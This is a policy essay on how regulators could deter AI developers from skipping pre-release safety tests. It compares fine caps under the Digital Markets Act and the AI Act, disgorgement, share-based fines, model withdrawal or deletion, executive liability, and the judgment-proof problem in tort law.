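In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers sell to customers (Ziady, 2026, *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals in a first*). Engadget's *Europe hits Google with $1 billion fine for boxing-out rivals* reports that Google made a profit of $112.1 billion in one quarter, but that figure is almost certainly revenue. At that pace, the legal maximum of 10% of annual revenue would be about $45 billion, so the fine was about 2% of the maximum.

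American pressure may have influenced the size of that fine, but the cap did not. Before the first fines under the Act, Bruegel warned that the threat of American tariffs might keep them modest. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (Network Law Review). Crofts (2026) thinks the Commission chose the figure for Google partly to avoid talk of "record fines" (*Google's EU digital fines point to delicate balancing act on US tech*). The Commission said it had considered the seriousness and duration of the violations, and noted that Google had begun making changes after "a constructive dialogue". We can't tell from the size of the fine alone which consideration mattered most.

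Even a modest fine provoked a strong American reaction. President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, the US trade law provision his administration has been using to build new tariffs. He also said the EU would have to reverse the fines completely, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Trump grozi Unii Europejskiej. Rozwścieczyła go kara dla Google*. Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal. A European regulator therefore has to consider that fining one American company could lead to tariffs on unrelated European exporters.

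The first fines under the AI Act may be similarly low. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office also wants a "constructive dialogue" with model providers. If the Commission fined the example firm 2% of its legal maximum, the firm would pay €6 million. At a 40% chance of punishment, the expected fine would be €2.4 million, compared with a gain of €400 million. Raising the cap would not help if the Commission used so little of it.

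The Commission has imposed much larger fines under ordinary competition law. Its €1.8 billion fine on Apple in 2024 included a lump sum 45 times the basic amount, according to Nizza and Poncibò (2024) in *Antitrust Mega Fines in Digital Markets and Their Impact on Compliance*. That implies a basic amount of about €40 million.

### Have large fines changed what companies do?

Nizza and Poncibò argue that very large European fines have led some technology companies to change their practices. They support this with a mathematical model, charts of fines and individual cases. The model assumes that European fines are larger than American ones and that other conditions are similar. These assumptions guarantee the result that European fines deter more, but the model cannot show whether the fines are large enough.

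The model also contains an error. In its simplest version, a company breaks the law with probability P and has an expected benefit of:

P(R − αF) − (1 − P)C

Here R is the gain from breaking the law, F is the fine, α is the chance of successful prosecution and C is the cost of complying. The company should comply whenever αF is larger than R + C. This is the earlier rule with the saved cost of compliance counted as part of the gain. Nizza and Poncibò instead derive a formula for the "optimal" probability of breaking the law. If the gain is €300 million, compliance costs €100 million and the expected fine is €200 million, their formula gives a probability of 200% when their additional factors have no effect. For any positive fine, it gives a result either above 100% or below zero.

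Their charts show that fines on large technology companies have risen, but not how the companies responded. Rising fines on the same company could even mean that earlier ones failed. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* puts Google's total EU liabilities at more than €10 billion. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rivals, and regulators now suspect similar behavior in other services. But the Digital Markets Act imposes new duties, so the recent violations don't prove that Google ignored the earlier fine.

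The individual cases are better evidence that firms changed their practices, but not that fines caused the changes. In 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million for keeping JuicePass, an app for finding electric car chargers, off its Android Auto platform. It also ordered Google to allow the app and to develop a template for similar apps. Because the order required the change, Google might have made it without the fine.

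The same problem arises with the €890 million fine. Google says complying means removing live hotel prices and other features from search, so its conduct is evidently changing. But it had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. At its current revenue, that could be more than $20 billion, over 20 times the original fine.

A better test would compare what companies do in countries with and without the rules, before and after a fine. A PYMNTS article (2025) discusses this approach for evaluating the Digital Markets Act, whose goals, such as fairness, are hard to measure. ICLE, a research centre critical of the Act, complains in *The Commission’s Seven Claims, Tested* that the Commission's own April 2026 review doesn't specify what would have happened without the Act. ICLE also claims that the Commission's earlier remedies cost European consumers money,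 a claim that needs the same kind of comparison.

The record of privacy fines is also unclear. In 2019 the US government fined Facebook $5 billion for failing to protect users' privacy, thousands of times the £500,000 that the UK had imposed a year earlier. Nizza and Poncibò call it a timid sign that American policy might be changing. European regulators later fined Meta €390 million under the General Data Protection Regulation over its use of personal data for advertising. The $5 billion fine didn't end the company's privacy disputes, but the European case involved different rules and a practice that began before 2019.

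Some researchers look at share prices instead, because investors react to a fine long before anyone can measure changes in conduct. Nizza and Poncibò cite evidence that companies convicted of breaking European competition law become less profitable and lose reputation. Allain and colleagues say that such losses may sometimes matter more than the fine. If so, a capped fine could deter firms more than its size alone would.

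A fall in the share price can also exaggerate the punishment, because it includes the loss of profits that the company was never entitled to. Suppose the Commission fined the example firm €300 million and made it withdraw the model before it had earned any of the expected €400 million gain. The firm's value could then fall by €700 million, the fine plus the expected gain, but the firm would be only €300 million worse off than if it had complied from the start.

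### Rare harms, large gains and fast growth

A cartel harms its customers with every sale, so researchers can estimate the damage from prices. The example firm's violation, by contrast, leads to a catastrophe only one time in a thousand. Even if 100 developers each skipped the same step, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe. A long period without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether fines were working. Researchers would have to count skipped precautions instead, which regulators rarely observe.

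Cartel profits also depend on sales. Under the assumptions in these studies, the extra profit is about 5% to 23% of annual sales in the affected market, so a fine based on those sales is somewhat related to the gain. An AI company may instead gain mainly through a higher valuation, and the cartel studies include no comparable gain.

Finally, the cartels in these studies sold products such as bananas, candle wax and flat glass, in markets that probably grew slowly. A fast-growing AI company may gain much more from delaying a fine. If it can earn 50% a year on its investments, a €1 billion fine paid after 5.5 years costs it only about €108 million in today's money. The same fine would cost a company earning 5% a year about €765 million.

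## What can be used when the fine reaches its cap?

At a 40% chance of punishment, the example firm must face a loss of at least €1 billion if caught, or 2.5 times its gain. The AI Act's 3% cap limits the fine to €300 million. Legislators could cover the other €700 million by changing the type of cap or adding other payments to the fine. Regulators can also restrict sales of the model, and the law can penalise the managers who decided to skip the test.

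### Caps that rise with the gain

Under section 3571(d) of the US federal criminal code, often called the Alternative Fines Act, a court may fine an offender up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss from the crime, whichever is greater. *Title 18*, the official text on govinfo, makes this an alternative to the limit in the law that the offender broke. A company faces the higher of the two limits, unless that law expressly excludes the alternative.

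If the cap is twice the gain, the example firm can be fined at most €800 million. At a 40% chance of punishment, it expects to pay €320 million, so skipping the step still leaves it €80 million ahead on average. A cap of twice the gain can deter only if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. The cap has to be at least 2.5 times the gain at a 40% chance, and five times at 20%. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers insider dealing, requires countries to allow fines of at least three times the profit. For the example firm, that would permit a fine of €1.2 billion, which is enough to deter it at a 40% chance of punishment.

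The part of the American rule based on loss would rarely help. Twice the loss would be €4 trillion if the catastrophe happened, far more than the firm could pay, and zero if it didn't.

The best-known test of the rule is the case of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of LCD screens that joined a price-fixing cartel. American antitrust law capped its fine at $100 million, but prosecutors asked for $1 billion. *AU Optronics Fined $500 Million in Closely Watched Criminal Price-Fixing Trial* (Reinhart, 2012) reports that the jury found the cartel had gained at least $500 million, which made a $1 billion fine lawful. The judge imposed $500 million because she was unwilling to fine one company more than all the other members combined. The Ninth Circuit upheld the fine in *United States v. Hsiung* (2014) and confirmed that a court can count the whole cartel's gains against each member.

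The rule therefore raised the maximum fine tenfold and the actual fine fivefold. That may still have been too little to deter a cartel. Seven other companies had already pleaded guilty in the same US Department of Justice investigation, with fines totaling more than $890 million. AU Optronics' fine brings the total to about $1.4 billion, or 2.8 times the minimum gain the jury found. Leaving aside prison and customers' lawsuits, fines of that size deter a cartel only if it thinks its chance of punishment is at least 36%. The true gain was probably above the jury's minimum, so the necessary chance was probably higher. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons notes that the court also gave AU Optronics three years to pay.

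Proving the gain is the main difficulty. The US Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum for a substantial criminal fine. Judges can also refuse to use the alternative cap if doing so would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. If prosecutors could prove only the easiest €150 million of the example firm's gain, the cap would be €300 million, no higher than the AI Act's.

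But a gain-based cap can't make matters worse if it applies only when it is higher than the existing cap. German securities law already works this way. Hüttemann explains that many of its fines have an alternative limit, set at a multiple of the benefit from the violation, and that the higher limit applies. Like the AI Act's fines, these are administrative, so no jury has to agree on the figure.

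US prosecutors couldn't use section 3571(d) against a developer merely for skipping a safety test, because that isn't a federal crime. Lying to investors or the government about the test might be.

### Taking back the profit

Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit from wrongdoing. It can come on top of a fine, so the example firm could lose its €400 million gain and pay the €300 million maximum fine, for a total of €700 million. At a 40% chance of punishment, the firm would lose €280 million on average and still come out €120 million ahead. The combination deters the firm only if the chance of punishment is at least about 57%. Disgorgement alone deters it only if punishment is certain.

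Disgorgement helps more where the cap on fines is a little higher. With it, the example firm's cap needs to be only 6% of turnover instead of 10%, because a €600 million fine and the €400 million gain add up to €1 billion.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, routinely uses disgorgement. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that the money should be "awarded for victims". One appeals court then required the SEC to show that investors had been harmed, while two others did not (Patterson Belknap, *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*).

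That principle suits AI, because when a developer skips a test, usually nobody can prove a loss. The ruling covers only securities law, so it would apply to an AI developer that misled investors about its testing but not to one that just failed to test. It may also slow disgorgement if defendants now have a right to a jury trial, a question Justice Thomas raised in a separate opinion, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

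Germany reaches a similar result without a separate order. According to a briefing from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, a fine for an administrative offence should exceed the offender's economic benefit, and the authority may go above the statutory maximum if necessary. The authority still has to set one fine for the whole offence. *Bußgeldbemessung unter Berücksichtigung des durch die Tat gezogenen wirtschaftlichen Vorteils* (2024), a German ruling in a road traffic case, held that a court can't choose a suitable fine and then add the benefit to it. If Article 101 contained the German rule, the Commission could fine the example firm more than €400 million. The firm would then no longer profit if it were certain to be fined, but at a 40% chance of punishment it would still skip the step unless the fine far exceeded its gain.

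Disgorgement has the same weakness as a gain-based cap, because it takes back only the profit the regulator can prove. If the regulator proves €150 million of profit and the fine is €300 million, the example firm expects to lose €180 million. Shifting part of the burden of proof to the firm would help. American courts accept a reasonable estimate of the profit from the SEC, and the defendant then has to show that the estimate is wrong. An AI developer is well placed to do that because it has the launch plans and sales records.

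### Payments that grow with time

Some laws set a fine for each day of a violation. In the Southern Union case, a gas company stored mercury without a permit, and the law allowed $50,000 a day. Officials counted 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million. The trial judge imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million community service obligation, but the Supreme Court ruled against that sentence because the jury had not determined how long the violation lasted. For AI, lawmakers would also have to decide whether a skipped test counts as a violation for one day or for every day the untested model is on sale.

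A periodic penalty payment begins when a company fails to obey an order and continues until it complies. Under the Digital Markets Act, the rate can be up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, the example firm would pay about €1.37 million a day, or €500 million a year.

Such payments would quickly persuade the firm to run the missing test, but would do much less to deter it from skipping the test. Once the regulator ordered the test, the firm could run it and keep its head start. If the test took three months, the firm would pay €125 million on top of the €300 million fine. At a 40% chance of punishment, the expected cost would be €170 million, well below the firm's gain.

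Periodic payments are better suited to a company that refuses to let the regulator inspect its model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for AI Act cases, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that knew its model had a serious flaw might prefer a single capped fine to an inspection, but a charge that rose every day would make refusing more expensive.

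It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The first paragraph of Article 101, in the European Commission's published text, authorises only fines, but a later sentence says what to consider when setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, doesn't settle the question. It says that providers' duties should be enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines" and doesn't name any other payment. The 2026 regulation is also unclear. It sets time limits for imposing and collecting periodic payments, but it describes the Commission's power as a power to fine and gives no daily rate.

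The AI Act probably does not grant this power, although one could argue that its references to the power would then be pointless. A penalty normally needs a clear legal basis, and both the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have a separate article that grants the power and limits the rate. The references in the AI Act look like leftovers from drafting. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to Article 101.

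Until then, as a rough substitute, the Commission can order a provider to comply and fine it if it ignores the order. If each ignored order counts as a new violation, a provider that keeps refusing could pay 3% of turnover several times.

Companies object that payments that grow every day punish them for contesting an order that may be wrong. A court can suspend the payments during an appeal, or refund them if the company wins.

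### Fines in shares

In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed that convicted companies pay fines in newly issued shares. He worried that a cash fine large enough to deter might force a company to dismiss workers or close plants. Instead, the company would give the shares to a crime victims' fund, which could sell them. The company would keep its cash, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

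Suppose the example firm is worth €50 billion and has a billion shares, worth €50 each. To pay €1 billion, it issues about 20.4 million new shares to the fund. The fund then owns 2% of the company, and the share price falls to €49. Shareholders lose as much as they would from a cash fine of €1 billion, but the firm has as much money as before to spend on safety.

The advantage of fining a company in shares comes from setting the cap as a percentage of its equity instead of its turnover. If the cap stays at €300 million, a €1 billion fine exceeds it whether the company pays in cash or shares. A fine of 3% of the example firm's shares would cost its owners €1.5 billion. At a 40% chance of punishment, the expected cost is €600 million, so the firm would comply.

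The difference is much greater for a company whose value far exceeds its sales. Three per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was about $29 billion, compared with its turnover cap of $138 million. Legislators would presumably choose a lower percentage, but even 0.1% of the shares would have been worth $965 million, seven times the turnover cap. A fine in shares can also be imposed on a developer with no sales. Unlisted companies don't need to be valued, because the law can specify the percentage of shares.

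Coffee also expected such fines to influence managers, because their own shares and options would lose value and an outsider could buy the fund's block of shares as the first step in a takeover.

No legislature seems to have adopted the idea as a criminal penalty. The nearest precedents are settlements in which victims received shares as compensation. For example, when the asbestos producer Johns-Manville emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, a trust for people harmed by asbestos received a large part of the company's stock.

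A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have a financial reason to be lenient with it. The fund could avoid most of this conflict by holding shares without votes and selling them on a fixed timetable. Under any design, a fine in shares would be worth nothing if a catastrophe had already wiped out the developer's value.

### Taking the product off the market

An order to stop selling a model costs the firm whatever those sales are worth, and the cap on fines doesn't limit that loss. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may talk to the provider first. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

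The 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the law. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

Suppose the example firm makes a quarter of its sales, or €2.5 billion a year, in the EU. If it stopped selling there, it would save €1.5 billion a year on computing power and other running costs, so it would lose €1 billion a year in profit. A year off the market would therefore cost the firm as much as the €1 billion fine that the Commission can't impose. If the Commission also imposed the €300 million fine that it can, about eight and a half months off the market would bring the total to €1 billion.

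The real loss could be larger, because customers who switch to a rival may never return. Rivals then gain the advantage that the firm hoped to win by launching early. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the value of that advantage, as it would have to when calculating a fine.

Withdrawal also takes effect sooner than most fines. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, but steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. If the example firm discounts future payments at 10% a year, a €300 million fine paid after ten years is equivalent to paying €116 million today.

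There is some evidence that losing a market changes a company's conduct quickly. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. A fine would probably have taken years and changed less. But these changes took OpenAI little work, and a company might resist for longer if the regulator wanted it to repeat months of safety work.

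The Commission's power has several gaps:

- A provider that ignores a withdrawal request faces another fine capped at 3% of turnover. If that happened only once a year, the example firm would rather pay €300 million than give up €1 billion of European profit, though many business customers would probably avoid a model sold in defiance of the Commission.
- The trade publication PPC Land reports that full enforcement against models already on the market before August 2025 doesn't begin until August 2027.
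- A developer can't recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.
- Article 93 doesn't mention emergency measures, so a provider might argue in court that the 2026 regulation gives the Commission a power that the Act does not.

The larger problem is that withdrawal harms people who did nothing wrong. If 20,000 businesses had built products on the example firm's model and each spent €50,000 on switching to another, they would lose €1 billion, as much as the firm. A regulator that knows this will hesitate to order a withdrawal, and the firm will expect it to. If the firm thinks the Commission would withdraw the model in only one in ten cases where it proves a violation, the expected cost of a year's withdrawal falls from €400 million to €40 million. The firm can make withdrawal even less likely by quickly signing up hospitals, banks and public services, which gives it another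 reason to launch early.

Narrower orders are easier to carry out. The regulator could let existing customers keep the model while barring the firm from taking new ones, or it could act before the release, when nobody depends on the model yet. It could also delay the firm's next model. If the firm saved three months by skipping the test, and loses as much from a month of delay as it gains from a month's head start, then at a 40% chance of punishment the delay has to be seven and a half months to offset the gain. Bova and colleagues' model of AI regulation included a similar penalty. A delay postpones the new model's benefits for everyone, but it doesn't interrupt services people already use.

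### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has sometimes gone further and made companies destroy their algorithms. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million.

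Deleting the model stops a company from keeping the main benefit of its wrongdoing. If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it could have continued to use what its software had learned from them. The penalty also rises with the cost of losing the model. Suppose the example firm would have to spend €800 million to retrain its model and would lose another €600 million in profit during the interruption. With a 40% chance of deletion, its expected loss would be €560 million, more than its €400 million gain.

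However, these cases are weak precedents for deleting a model because its developer skipped a safety test. Both companies agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose them on a developer that contested them. The wrongdoing also lay in how the companies built their models. If a developer used lawful data but skipped a test, the obvious remedy is to run the test, and destroying a model that might pass would waste everything spent on it. Deletion makes more sense for a model that has failed and that nobody knows how to fix. Even then, a regulator may prefer to have the developer store the model securely because researchers could learn from its faults, although someone might steal it.

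### Penalties for the people who decide

A sanction on a manager has to offset only the manager's own gain, not the firm's. The executive in the earlier example stood to gain €5.4 million from skipping the test. Offsetting that would have taken a €13.5 billion fine on the company, because the executive owns only a thousandth of it. A personal loss of €13.5 million would have the same effect.

Clawback, which takes back the executive's €5 million bonus, isn't enough for the same reason that disgorgement isn't. At a 40% chance of punishment, the executive expects to lose €2 million and remains €3.4 million ahead. Adding a five-year ban from running companies could make the penalty large enough to deter. If the ban cost the executive €2 million a year in pay, the total loss, including the bonus, would be €15 million and the expected loss €6 million.

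Rules for recovering executives' bonuses and banning people from running companies already exist, but few cover AI safety. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule doesn't apply to bonuses that depended on an unsafe launch. British courts can ban people from running companies for up to 15 years, including for breaches of competition law. Article 101 of the AI Act allows only fines on the provider.

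Criminal courts can also imprison executives, as they did in the AU Optronics case. The company's former president and a former vice-president were each sentenced to three years in prison and fined $200,000. Ten executives from the wider investigation had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced to a total of 2,681 days, an average of about nine months. But price-fixing was already punishable by prison in the United States when the cartel began in 2001, and that didn't deter these executives, perhaps because they thought nobody would find out.

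Better evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century banking. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England from 1867 to 1880, when bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed, so bankers in those couples had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Since the date of a wedding probably had little to do with a banker's character, the difference in liability is a plausible cause.

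Modern evidence is weaker. Since 2016 British banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can penalise managers who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in their area. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the system had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules are working, so this shows little more than that they took the rules seriously.

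Large AI developers share the problem that these banking rules try to solve. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this the problem of "many hands", in which a company causes harm but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. He proposes making AI developers liable through corporate governance rules and offences that don't require proof of intent. Naming one executive in advance as responsible for pre-release testing would make it much easier to decide whom to punish. The UK's Online Safety Act has a narrow version of this. A senior manager named in the regulator's request can commit a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers it.

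A developer could give the title to a scapegoat, such as a safety manager who has no power to delay a launch. The law can make this harder by requiring the named person to have authority over the release date, and by holding the chief executive responsible if nobody has that authority. In the AU Optronics trial, the jury convicted two men who had run the company, acquitted two subordinates, and couldn't agree on a third. One trial doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a court can distinguish between those who made the decision and those who carried it out.

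Strict personal liability might also drive good people away from safety jobs or lead those who stay to block every release. A rule that punishes managers only for failing to take reasonable steps reduces that risk but makes cases harder to prove. If the chance of punishing the executive fell to 20%, the personal loss needed would double to €27 million.

Finally, the firm may try to cover the manager's losses. It gains €400 million from the violation, so it could offer an extra €13.5 million. American criminal law generally forbids companies to pay fines that a court imposes on their executives, unless state law expressly allows it, but it is harder to stop a company from paying a higher salary in advance. Prison and career bans are harder to compensate for, which is a reason to keep them available for the worst conduct, such as falsifying test results.

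### Comparing the tools

The Commission can combine sanctions when no single one is large enough. It could fine the example firm €300 million and bar it from taking new European customers until it had lost another €700 million. At a 40% chance of punishment, the total loss must be at least 2.5 times the gain. The table compares the tools using the assumptions above.

| Tool | Loss if punished, compared with the gain | Available for AI safety violations today? | Harm to third parties |
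|---|---|---|---|
| Fine capped at twice the gain | 2 times | Only if the violation is also a US federal crime | Low |
| Fine capped at three times the gain | 3 times | No | Low |
| Disgorgement plus a 3% fine | 1.75 times | Not under the AI Act; in the US, if the developer misled investors | Low |
| Periodic payments of 5% of daily turnover | 1.25 times for each year of delay | Probably not under the AI Act | Low |
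| Fine of 3% of the company's shares | 3.75 times | No | Low |
| Withdrawal from the EU for a year | 2.5 times | Yes, though not yet fully for older models | High if many businesses rely on the model |
| Deletion of the model | 3.5 times | In US settlements over misused data, but untested for skipped safety tests | High if the model is widely used |
| Clawback and a five-year ban for the executive | 2.8 times the executive's own gain | Not under the AI Act | Low, unless the wrong person takes the blame |

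## What changes when the harm exceeds everything the firm owns?

The example firm can pay €50 billion, so it could afford the €1 billion loss that would deter it from skipping the safety step, but not the damages for a catastrophe. If skipping the step led to €2 trillion of harm, a court could order the firm to pay for all of it, but the victims would collect at most €50 billion, or 2.5%. With a 0.1% chance of that catastrophe, skipping the step causes €2 billion of expected harm, but the firm expects to pay only 0.1% of €50 billion, or €50 million. It gains €400 million by skipping the step, so the threat of damages doesn't stop it.

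### Why the firm ignores most of the harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 is only as careful as they would be if the most they could owe were $30,000, because they cannot lose the other $70,000.

In Shavell's model, care is costly but makes an accident less likely. Call the cost of care x, the chance of an accident at that level of care r(x), and the harm H. The best level of care for society has the lowest total of care costs and expected harm:

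x + r(x)H

A strictly liable firm that can pay only A, which is less than H, minimises x + r(x)A instead. It stops adding precautions once the next one would cost more than it saves the firm, even if it would save everyone else far more. If the firm's assets are small enough, it takes no precautions.

If doubling a firm's safety spending halves its chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm minimizes its total expected cost by spending in proportion to the square root of what it can lose. A firm that can lose only a fortieth of the harm would spend about 16% of the right amount, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be more than six times what it should be.

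Victims may also fail to trace the harm to the firm or to prove their case. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, allows for this by multiplying the most the firm can pay by the chance that victims sue. At a 50% chance, the example firm's expected payment falls from €50 million to €25 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should keep this problem separate from the firm's inability to pay, and the remedies do differ. A court can offset a 50% chance of escape by doubling the damages if the firm can pay them, but doubling a €2 trillion claim makes no difference to a firm with €50 billion.

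Damages alone would deter the example firm only if it had at least €400 billion to lose, because a 0.1% chance of losing €400 billion is an expected loss of €400 million, which equals its gain from skipping the step. Some AI companies, such as Anthropic, are worth more than that. But a more valuable company probably also gains more from launching early. The example firm's gain is 0.8% of its €50 billion value. At the same percentage, a company worth €1 trillion would gain €8 billion by skipping the step and expect to lose only €1 billion. If the gain stays at 0.8% of value, the prospect of losing everything would deter a company of any size only if skipping the step added at least a 0.8% chance of catastrophe.

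Even without a catastrophe, a small company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) point out in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that start-ups selling AI legal advice can serve thousands of users with very few assets. If one error cost 10,000 users €2,000 each, the harm would be €20 million, which could be many times what the company owned. Many of these providers also disclaim liability in their terms of service.

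### Does negligence work better?

Shavell found that a firm with limited assets may still take proper care under negligence when it would take too little under strict liability. This is because proper care frees a firm from having to pay under negligence but only lowers its chance of having to pay under strict liability.

Suppose the example firm's model has a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe even with the safety step, and a 0.3% chance without it. Under strict liability, taking the step cuts the firm's expected payment from €150 million to €100 million, saving it €50 million. Under negligence, the step cuts the payment from €150 million to zero. That saving is three times as large, but still well below the €400 million the firm gains by skipping the step. To be deterred, a firm would need at least €133 billion or so to lose under negligence, compared with €400 billion under strict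 liability.

The difference may be smaller in court. If the firm can show that the catastrophe would have happened even with the test, it normally owes nothing for skipping it, and the incentive falls back towards €50 million.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but doesn't use up money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, his ranking reverses and strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Most AI safety work costs money, so the reversal could matter here. Money a firm spends on care is no longer there for victims to claim, so if the firm goes bankrupt anyway, the care has cost it nothing. For a rare catastrophe, this hardly changes the firm's decision. If the example firm spent €400 million on safety and then had a 0.2% chance of bankruptcy, the effect would be worth less than €1 million to it.

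### How firms can make themselves poorer

A firm can also reduce what it stands to lose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) gives the example of New York's taxis in the 1990s, when most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. A cab owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that accident victims could claim little. Owners of large fleets also divided their cabs among companies with only two or three medallions each. The paper's 2005 draft describes a man left permanently disabled by an accident, who won $3.2 million from a jury and settled for $132,000.

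Che and Spier's main result is that borrowing can either help or hurt safety. In their example, a cab owner needs $300 to buy a medallion and will earn another $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. By making an effort worth $18, the owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The effort is worth making for society, because it prevents $100 of expected harm. Whether the owner makes it depends on the loan:

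| Loan | Owner's loss in an accident | Value to the owner of a 10-point lower risk | Does the owner make the $18 effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, repaid before victims | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| $300, repaid after victims | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| $300, with the lender liable for harm the owner can't pay for | $111 | $11.10 | No |
| $500, repaid before victims, with the spare cash taken out | Nothing | Nothing | No |

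A lender who is repaid after the victims loses everything in an accident and charges more interest to cover that risk. The owner then has less to lose and takes less care. Making the lender liable reduces care even more. Che and Spier therefore propose repaying lenders before victims only up to a fixed limit, here the $300 that the business needs. Any further borrowing would be repaid after the victims' claims, so it would no longer protect the owner's assets from those claims.

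An AI developer could borrow against its data centres, or sell them and lease them back. Che and Spier's draft points out that this keeps assets from victims only if the cash leaves the firm, for example as dividends, because victims could otherwise claim the cash. If the example firm borrowed €30 billion this way and paid it to shareholders, victims could collect at most €20 billion and the firm's expected payment would fall to €20 million. The firm would skip the €400 million step with or without the loan, but after borrowing it would also skip an equally effective €30 million step that it would otherwise have taken.

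Lenders can raise interest rates when they face more risk, but accident victims have no contract to adjust. Squire (2009) argues that dividing a firm's assets in these ways therefore takes wealth from victims. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that victims may also struggle to enforce a court judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurred.

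It is unclear how often liability drives companies to do this. Che and Spier cite a study in which Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% rise in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies moving hazardous work to small ones. But Brooks found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of their work in-house, perhaps because they needed more control over safety. AI developers might respond by moving hazardous work out or by bringing more of it in-house.

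Courts can sometimes make a parent company or other shareholders pay a company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". They may not do this just because the company has little capital. In *Walkovsky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case about a cab business that had put each cab in its own company, the court refused to pierce the veil on that ground alone. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have assets of their own and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that decides when its AI subsidiary releases a model fits that description better than an investor with a small stake.

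A law could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in a bad accident but only $100,000 on average, and a $2 million minimum would exclude owners with less who would gladly have paid the $100,000. Shavell repeats the warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). A minimum that had to match a €2 trillion catastrophe would exclude every AI developer.

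### Competition and self-interest

Competition gives AI developers another reason to neglect the harm. Friedman describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might prefer to slow down but none can trust the others to do so. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been slow to pursue AI and humanoid robots until he decided that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

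Even the fear of ruin can make a firm less careful when it is racing rivals. A catastrophe would cost the example firm's owners their €50 billion, but so would losing to a rival. If they think that waiting for the test adds a 1% chance that a rival will put them out of business, waiting costs them €500 million on average, ten times what they expect to lose from a catastrophe. A rule that binds every developer reduces the fear of losing to a rival, because a firm that runs the test no longer falls behind others that skip it. But firms may still be tempted to skip the test to get ahead of rivals that run it.

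Weil notes that developers and their customers also keep most of the benefits of more capable AI. In the example, though, 97.5% of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm. Trout adds that markets discipline companies better when accidents harm their own customers, who can go elsewhere. People who were never customers can't put that pressure on a developer.

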